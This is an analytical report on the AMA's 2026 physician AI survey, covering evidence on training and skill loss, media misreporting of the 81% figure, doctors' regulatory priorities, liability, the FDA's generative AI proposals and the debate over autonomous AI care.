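The few studies that compare ways of training doctors are mildly encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented ones could account for the difference.

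*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment with 12 radiology residents learning to read breast ultrasound. Those who learned with AI averaged 52 points after training, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

In a randomized trial of 45 first-year ultrasound residents, the best method was ChatGPT-4o plus a weekly hour with an attending physician who corrected its answers (*ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*). The residents who learned from textbooks and websites didn't get that hour with a physician, so the physician's teaching may explain much of the difference between the two groups.

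These experiments used AI to teach. The survey's respondents are presumably more worried about AI that does their work for them, and the best experiment on that kind of use involved software engineers. Lenharo reports that the AI company Anthropic had 52 engineers complete a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly at diagnosing errors in code, which is close to what doctors must do when they check a draft. But the experiment covered one task and doesn't show what happens over years of residency.

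Good performance with AI doesn't show whether people can perform as well without it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the model alone. The students had the model during the test, so their scores don't show what they had learned.

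Trainees may also be more likely to rely too much on AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

### Uses for which nobody has measured skill loss

Of the seven common uses in the AMA's results, researchers have directly measured what doctors can do unaided after a period with AI only for assistive diagnosis, and only for growths in the bowel. There seem to be no such studies for research summaries, discharge instructions and care plans, visit notes and billing codes, chart summaries, replies to patients or translation. There also seems to be no such study of doctors who regularly ask a chatbot about diagnosis or treatment, even though about half of what clinicians ask OpenEvidence concerns clinical decisions. The AAMC is right that there is little evidence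 of widespread skill loss, but that is mostly because few researchers have looked for it.

Few patients would suffer if doctors forgot how to choose billing codes, but losing the ability to write notes could matter more, because some doctors work out what they think while they write. In the AMA's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, one physician asks whether residents should have to show that they can write a note before using a tool that writes it for them. A residency program could test this skill by having residents write a few notes each year without the AI scribe.

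## Reactions to the survey and physicians' conditions for using more AI

Most coverage of the survey repeated the AMA's claim that 81% of doctors use AI, and some claimed more. Doctors ranked proof of safety and protection of privacy first among the things that would help them adopt AI, and they ranked clear liability rules above any other regulation. By December 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had asked for comments on generative AI but hadn't turned them into rules. The question of who pays when AI harms a patient was still largely unsettled.

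### How the 81% spread

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, presented the findings at HIMSS, a health technology conference in Las Vegas, the week the AMA published them. The AMA's March list of its press mentions (AMA, 2026) includes a Forbes story headlined "4 in 5 doctors now use AI in their practices" and a Medscape article by Whyte. Whyte wrote that about 38% of physicians reported using AI in 2023 and that "Today, that number is 81%", but only the 81% figure includes doctors who were unsure what their practice offers.

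Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026) rounded the figure to 80% and kept the word "use". Becker's Physician Leadership added a frequency, writing that more than four in five physicians are "regularly using" AI in their practices, and GRIP's *More than 80% of physicians use AI regularly* (2026) makes the same claim in its headline. The AMA's only published result on frequency covers private use, so these outlets may have conflated the two results. Becker's also gives the correct description, "awareness or use", a few lines after the incorrect one.

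Some coverage also wrongly applied the 81% figure to particular tasks. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds*, over 80% of physicians use AI "to tackle documentation and other administrative tasks". O'Reilly wrote for the AMA's news service that the "vast majority" use it to follow research, create discharge instructions, document visits and more. In the survey, fewer than 40% of physicians reported using AI for any single task on the AMA's list, and 28% reported using it for the task that covers visit notes.

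TechTarget reported only the 72% figure, while EMARKETER reported both numbers. The AMA's list shows that Fast Company was still citing the older figure of 66% on March 31, almost three weeks after the new result came out.

Some commentators drew conclusions from the survey about things it didn't measure. On the day of publication, Physicians Practice (2026) described a widening gap between the AI that staff already use and what their organizations have approved, trained them for or written policies on, and called this the central tension in the AMA's data. HealthLeaders likewise concluded that doctors are adopting AI faster than governance is evolving. They may well be right, since Doximity's surveys found that few doctors have clear rules for AI at work. But the AMA's published results don't give the share of practices with an AI policy or the share of tools that an employer approved.

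In June, a contributor to MedCity News (2026) used the survey to argue that hospitals should supply approved AI tools, because data may leave secure systems when doctors bring their own. The contributor wrote that 73% of physicians see "more and more opportunities" for AI to automate administrative work, but the AMA reported that figure for only one year, so it doesn't show a trend. The fact that doctors worry more about privacy with outside tools would have supported the argument better.

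Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas association's committee on health information technology and augmented intelligence, welcomed the findings. He called himself "incredibly supportive" of the technology but warned that AI agents "do not always have enterprise level security" and that some platforms could share patients' data with other developers. In the association's own 2025 survey, 56% of Texas physicians expected AI to have both good and bad effects on health care.

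Little of this coverage questioned the survey's method, though the AMA gave no response rate. The survey circulated again in December 2026 without new data, and the AMA's news article about it is still dated March 12.

### Proof of safety and protection of privacy

The AMA asked 1,490 doctors to rate how important each of 21 factors was in helping them adopt AI tools, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). Its chart covers the four factors below. The column for 3 was calculated by subtraction.

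| Factor | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted entity validates the tool's safety and efficacy and monitors it over time | 4% | 8% | 22% | 66% | 88% |
| The doctor's own practice or hospital and its EHR vendor assure data privacy | 4% | 10% | 16% | 70% | 86% |
| Leaders in the doctor's practice or specialty recommend the tool | 23% | 29% | 27% | 21% | 48% |
| Other physicians the doctor knows use the tool | 28% | 28% | 25% | 19% | 44% |

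TechTarget reported that 70% of physicians gave privacy the highest importance rating and 66% gave it to safety validation. The AMA combined the two highest ratings, which brought privacy to 86% and validation to 88%. The order differs, but this matters little because few doctors consider either one unimportant.

The AMA also lists a designated channel for reporting problems, coverage under standard malpractice insurance, and smooth integration with the EHR among the top requirements. A majority of doctors rated 19 of the 21 factors as important. The two exceptions must be recommendations from leaders and use by other physicians, the only factors in the table below 50%.

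A doctor can rate all 21 factors very important without giving anything up, and hardly anyone would tell a survey that safety doesn't matter. Doctors' behavior suggests that they don't treat validation as a strict condition for using AI. Research summaries were the fastest-growing use on the AMA's list, yet researchers still know little about how reliable reference chatbots are on questions about treatment and doses. Many doctors evidently start using a tool and hope the evidence will follow, or rely on their own checking.

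Doctors may also underrate their colleagues' influence. Only 44% said it was important that physicians they know use a tool. But when the AMA asked 1,262 doctors to pick the two things that would help them most in evaluating or implementing AI, 24% chose access to experts or to practices that had succeeded with it, compared with 25% for a step-by-step guide and 33% for clinical evidence.

The AMA didn't define "trusted entity". It could be the FDA for software that checks photographs of the retina. For an AI scribe, it might be a hospital, a specialty society or a university that ran a trial. Scribes from Microsoft, Nabla and Abridge have been through randomized trials, unlike most tools on the AMA's list. But the condition also includes monitoring over time, and a trial that ended in early 2025 doesn't show how well a scribe works after later updates.

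Some physicians have nobody to give them the privacy assurance they want. A hospital can vouch for tools it has bought and checked, but nobody does this for a doctor who uses a chatbot on her own phone. The owner of a solo practice has to read the contract herself.

### A say in choosing the tools

In the survey, 55% of doctors wanted to be consulted on decisions about AI in their practice, and 30% wanted responsibility for putting it in place. In its press release, the AMA combined these figures and described the 85% as support for "shared ownership" of the decisions. That overstates what the 55% wanted, since a hospital can consult its doctors without following their advice. Taking responsibility requires time that most doctors would have to find between patients.

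The AMA didn't publish how many doctors already have a say, so we don't know how many want one but don't have it. Even where a health system consults its doctors, as McLeod Health did when it chose an AI scribe, most of them may have no vote, though they may be glad that some colleagues do.

The AMA offers an eight-step guide to setting up AI governance for organizations that want to involve doctors. In a statement to the Senate health committee, it went further and argued that physicians should be full partners from a tool's design to its use in the clinic, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*. A hospital can make physicians partners in a tool's use on its own, but it depends on the developers to include them in the design.

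### Training

Of the 1,419 doctors who answered the question about AI training, 27% had received none. The AMA asked about eight sources, including medical school, residency, employers, professional societies and AI companies. Employers were the most common source of training.

The other 73% had often received very little training. Only 11% of them reported "a lot of" training from any source, which is about 8% of all the doctors who answered (0.11 × 0.73). So it's unsurprising that 92% wanted more.

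When physicians could choose several ways to receive AI training, 49% wanted it as part of learning the EHR, 46% while doing their jobs, 40% through an online continuing education course, and 39% in a live "sandbox", a copy of the software where mistakes do no harm. Only 14% wanted training from AI companies. Physicians may be sensibly reluctant to let sellers explain their own products' faults, although the companies know their products best. Those who learn about AI during EHR training may still hear from a vendor, since EHR companies sell many of the tools.

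The AMA's House of Delegates has since adopted a policy that calls training "highly recommended" before doctors use AI in the medical record, according to the AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. Under the policy, training should cover both the benefits and the potential harms of AI-generated documents. The recommendation doesn't oblige hospitals to pay for the hours doctors spend in training. The Texas association planned several AI courses for its annual conference in April, which helps the doctors who attend.

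More training may not stop faulty AI advice from misleading doctors, the problem that worries people most. In the Pakistani trial, doctors whose AI advice contained planted errors scored lower than those whose advice did not, despite 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat. A short module during EHR onboarding would presumably help less.

### Liability first, disclosure last

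The AMA also asked 1,419 doctors which of seven regulatory actions would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it. The doctors ranked the actions from 1 (most important) to 7.

| Regulatory action | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 |
| Post-market surveillance, including reports of harm and technology audits | 3.4 |
| More oversight of AI-enabled medical devices by bodies such as the FDA | 3.6 |
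| More oversight of AI tools that aren't medical devices | 4.1 |
| More requirements for insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary | 4.4 |
| More requirements for patients' consent to the use of AI | 4.7 |
| More requirements to disclose the use of AI to patients | 4.8 |

The ranking question is more informative than the ratings because doctors had to put some options below others. If they had ranked the actions at random, each would have averaged about 4.0 and come first about 14% of the time. Liability averaged a full place better, and 31% of doctors ranked it first.

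Vote splitting could have raised liability's share of first choices, which was 31%. The list has only one option about liability but three about checking AI tools (surveillance, device oversight and oversight of other tools), so doctors who care most about checking had to split their first choices among those three. But liability also has the best average rank, which vote splitting affects less. For a random sample, the margin of error on each average rank would be about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish liability from surveillance but not consent from disclosure.

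All seven options on the list add or clarify rules. A doctor who thinks medicine is already overregulated could only rank them by how much they disliked each one. The results therefore show which rules doctors would put first, but not whether they want more rules.

Patients might well rank the items differently. The AMA asked what would raise doctors' own trust in AI, and telling patients about an AI scribe doesn't make a doctor trust it more. Insurers' use of AI may have ranked fifth for the same reason, since doctors could be furious about automated denials and still see no connection with the tools in their own clinics.

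### Who pays when AI causes harm

If a reference chatbot gives a doctor a dose ten times too high and she prescribes it, the injured patient could blame her for not checking, the hospital for allowing the chatbot, or the developer for the wrong answer. If a doctor instead overrules an AI tool that warns of a heart attack, the patient's lawyer will ask why. Malpractice cases usually depend on whether the doctor gave care of an accepted standard, and it isn't clear when following or ignoring AI meets that standard.

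Doctors do not have the clear framework they ranked first. In August, Owens (2026) wrote in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the question of who would be liable for AI's errors remained largely unaddressed. The AMA's AI principles describe a "sweeping liability proposal" that federal health officials introduced in 2022, but it was part of a rule against discrimination in health programs, and discrimination is only one of the ways AI can harm a patient.

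Provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This argument is strong for faults that no single doctor could find, such as a model misreading one kind of scan in one patient out of 500, because the developer can test thousands of cases and change the software.

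The case for holding developers responsible is weaker when the doctor has information the software lacks. A developer can't tell that the patient in the room looks much sicker than her chart suggests, or that the doctor is using a general chatbot for a purpose it wasn't built for. FDA duties for developers also wouldn't determine who compensates an injured patient, which is mostly a matter for state law and the courts.

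There is also some tension between physicians asking for the final say and asking someone else to take the blame. The easiest way to reconcile the two is to split responsibility by type of error, with developers responsible for defects in the tool and doctors for using it unreasonably. Courts would then have to divide responsibility when both were at fault, as with the tenfold dose.

### What the FDA has proposed

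On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a nonbinding discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asked for views on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. These questions relate to the second and third priorities on doctors' list.

Generative AI is difficult for the FDA to evaluate because it can give an enormous number of different answers. A laboratory can test a blood pressure cuff across its whole range of readings, but nobody can test a chatbot on every question doctors might ask. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency is considering whether its established risk-based methods are still sufficient. Owens reports that one idea in the paper is to assess these devices somewhat as physicians are evaluated. Examiners test medical students on a sample of cases because they can't cover every possible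 patient.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) explains that the paper also sorts devices by how independently they act and how much damage a wrong output could do. A tool that gives patients general information would rank low on independence, and one that can start a clinical order itself would rank high. A wrong order for a powerful drug could do far more damage than a wrong order for a routine blood test.

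The Chamber, which represents device makers and health systems among other businesses, supports this approach. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. The AMA also called for risk-based oversight in its proposal to the FDA on generative AI, in line with its policy that regulation should reflect a system's likely harm and benefit. The two organizations could still disagree a great deal about where to set the boundaries between risk levels.

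The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

Post-market surveillance may be the hardest of the doctors' requests to meet. In comments on a separate FDA request, the American Hospital Association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk AI devices and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources for surveillance, according to 24x7. The hospitals' concern about cost is fair, since somebody has to collect and review the data.

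Reports of harm also depend on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the software. A surgeon can see that an implant has broken, but an error in an AI draft appears in the record as the doctor's own once the doctor signs it. Most physicians missed such errors in the simulation of replies to patients, and doctors can't report errors they miss. Doctors therefore have good reason to want regular audits as well as reports, since comparing a sample of outputs with the original conversation or chart would find more of these errors.

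Much of the AI that doctors use may stay outside these plans. The Chamber insists that "device" shouldn't cover software outside the legal definition of a medical device, which generally excludes administrative software such as billing tools. The discussion paper won't increase oversight of such tools, although more oversight of them ranked fourth in the survey, just below the FDA's oversight of devices.

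### Policies from the AMA

In June, the AMA's delegates adopted policies that call for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The delegates oppose letting "autonomous or semiautonomous AI systems" replace a physician's review in coverage decisions. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that they also want regulations requiring physicians to lead any use of AI in health care.

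AMA policies guide the association's lobbying, but insurers don't have to follow them unless a legislature or regulator requires it. Insurers' use of AI is central to the June policies, though it ranked fifth of seven among doctors' priorities in the survey. The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* describes a policy that recognizes a need to tell physicians and other health professionals whenever AI is used in clinical care. Clinicians may not know what their software contains. The lowest-ranked option in the survey was disclosure to patients rather than to clinicians.

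The timing of these policies is only weak evidence that they were the AMA's response to its survey. In December 2025, a month before the survey began, the AMA's Center for Digital Health and AI had already named policy and regulation as part of its work for 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI is ‘happening now’* reports that Whyte said at an event that month that too much regulation would "decrease action" and too little could harm patients.

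The AMA center that surveys doctors also lobbies on their behalf, which may affect what it asks them. An organization without a position could have asked whether any rules should be looser, or which tasks doctors would let AI do alone.

### How much control physicians should keep

The AMA's position has become more explicit over the year. In March, Whyte told The Wall Street Journal that the association doesn't support "autonomous tools independently deciding whether a patient needs a prescription renewal". He said a drug that is low-risk for one person might be high-risk for another. In letters described by Medical Economics, the AMA asked Congress for limits that would stop chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions. It also backed a ban on AI tools presenting themselves as licensed clinicians.

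In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society followed with a framework. Owens reports that it accepts that individual tasks will change but holds that the physician's responsibilities "remain remarkably stable". These include human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of the technology. In November the AMA took the position, set out in its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, that AI can't be licensed as a physician.

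In the same week as the August framework, the AMA's own journal *JAMA* published an opinion piece that argued the opposite. Its authors, who included former White House health policy adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, wrote that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They think AI that works better alone will probably be ready for some real medical workflows by 2030, and that keeping a person in the loop could make results worse. They also expect doctors to lose skills as they rely on AI, which would make their supervision less useful.

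Whyte answered that running a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". He asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people wouldn't, at least today, but their preference doesn't show which treatment is more likely to keep them alive. Calling medicine an art also doesn't address the claim that AI makes fewer mistakes.

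Trials of AI advice partly support Emanuel and his co-authors. In both the French kidney and Kenyan trials, the person in the loop rejected some of the software's good advice.

In both trials, however, the AI worked from facts that a person had already gathered. A few of the Kenyan tool's alerts were also unsafe or inappropriate. A clinical officer can reject such an alert, but an autonomous system would act on it. The AMA's better argument is that somebody has to examine the patient, notice when the facts don't fit and take responsibility for the outcome. Emanuel's group concedes part of this by calling for urgent work on liability and regulation.

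Both sides should also be candid about money. Physicians earn their living from tasks that AI might take over, and the AMA already lobbies to keep other professions from doing more of them. Companies that sell autonomous care would profit if AI took over those tasks. Patients who can't get an appointment also have a stake, because their realistic alternative to a chatbot may be several weeks without care.

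The survey doesn't show whether most doctors think AI should ever act without a doctor, because the AMA published no question on this. The 85% who want a say were asked about adopting tools in their own practices. A doctor's view could also depend on the task, since a psychiatrist might reject a chatbot therapist but be happy to let software renew a stable patient's blood pressure tablets.

The dispute may first become practical over prescription renewals. Owens writes that autonomous AI care is poised to grow quickly in Utah with little regulation, with a company called Doctronic involved in AI prescriptions there. Researchers could test Whyte's objection to such renewals by randomly assigning stable patients to have their prescriptions renewed by software alone or by a doctor. They could send doubtful cases in both groups to a second doctor, then count missed drug interactions, hospital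 visits and patients who ran out of tablets. If the software overlooked patients for whom a usually safe drug was dangerous, the AMA would have much better evidence than a survey of physicians.
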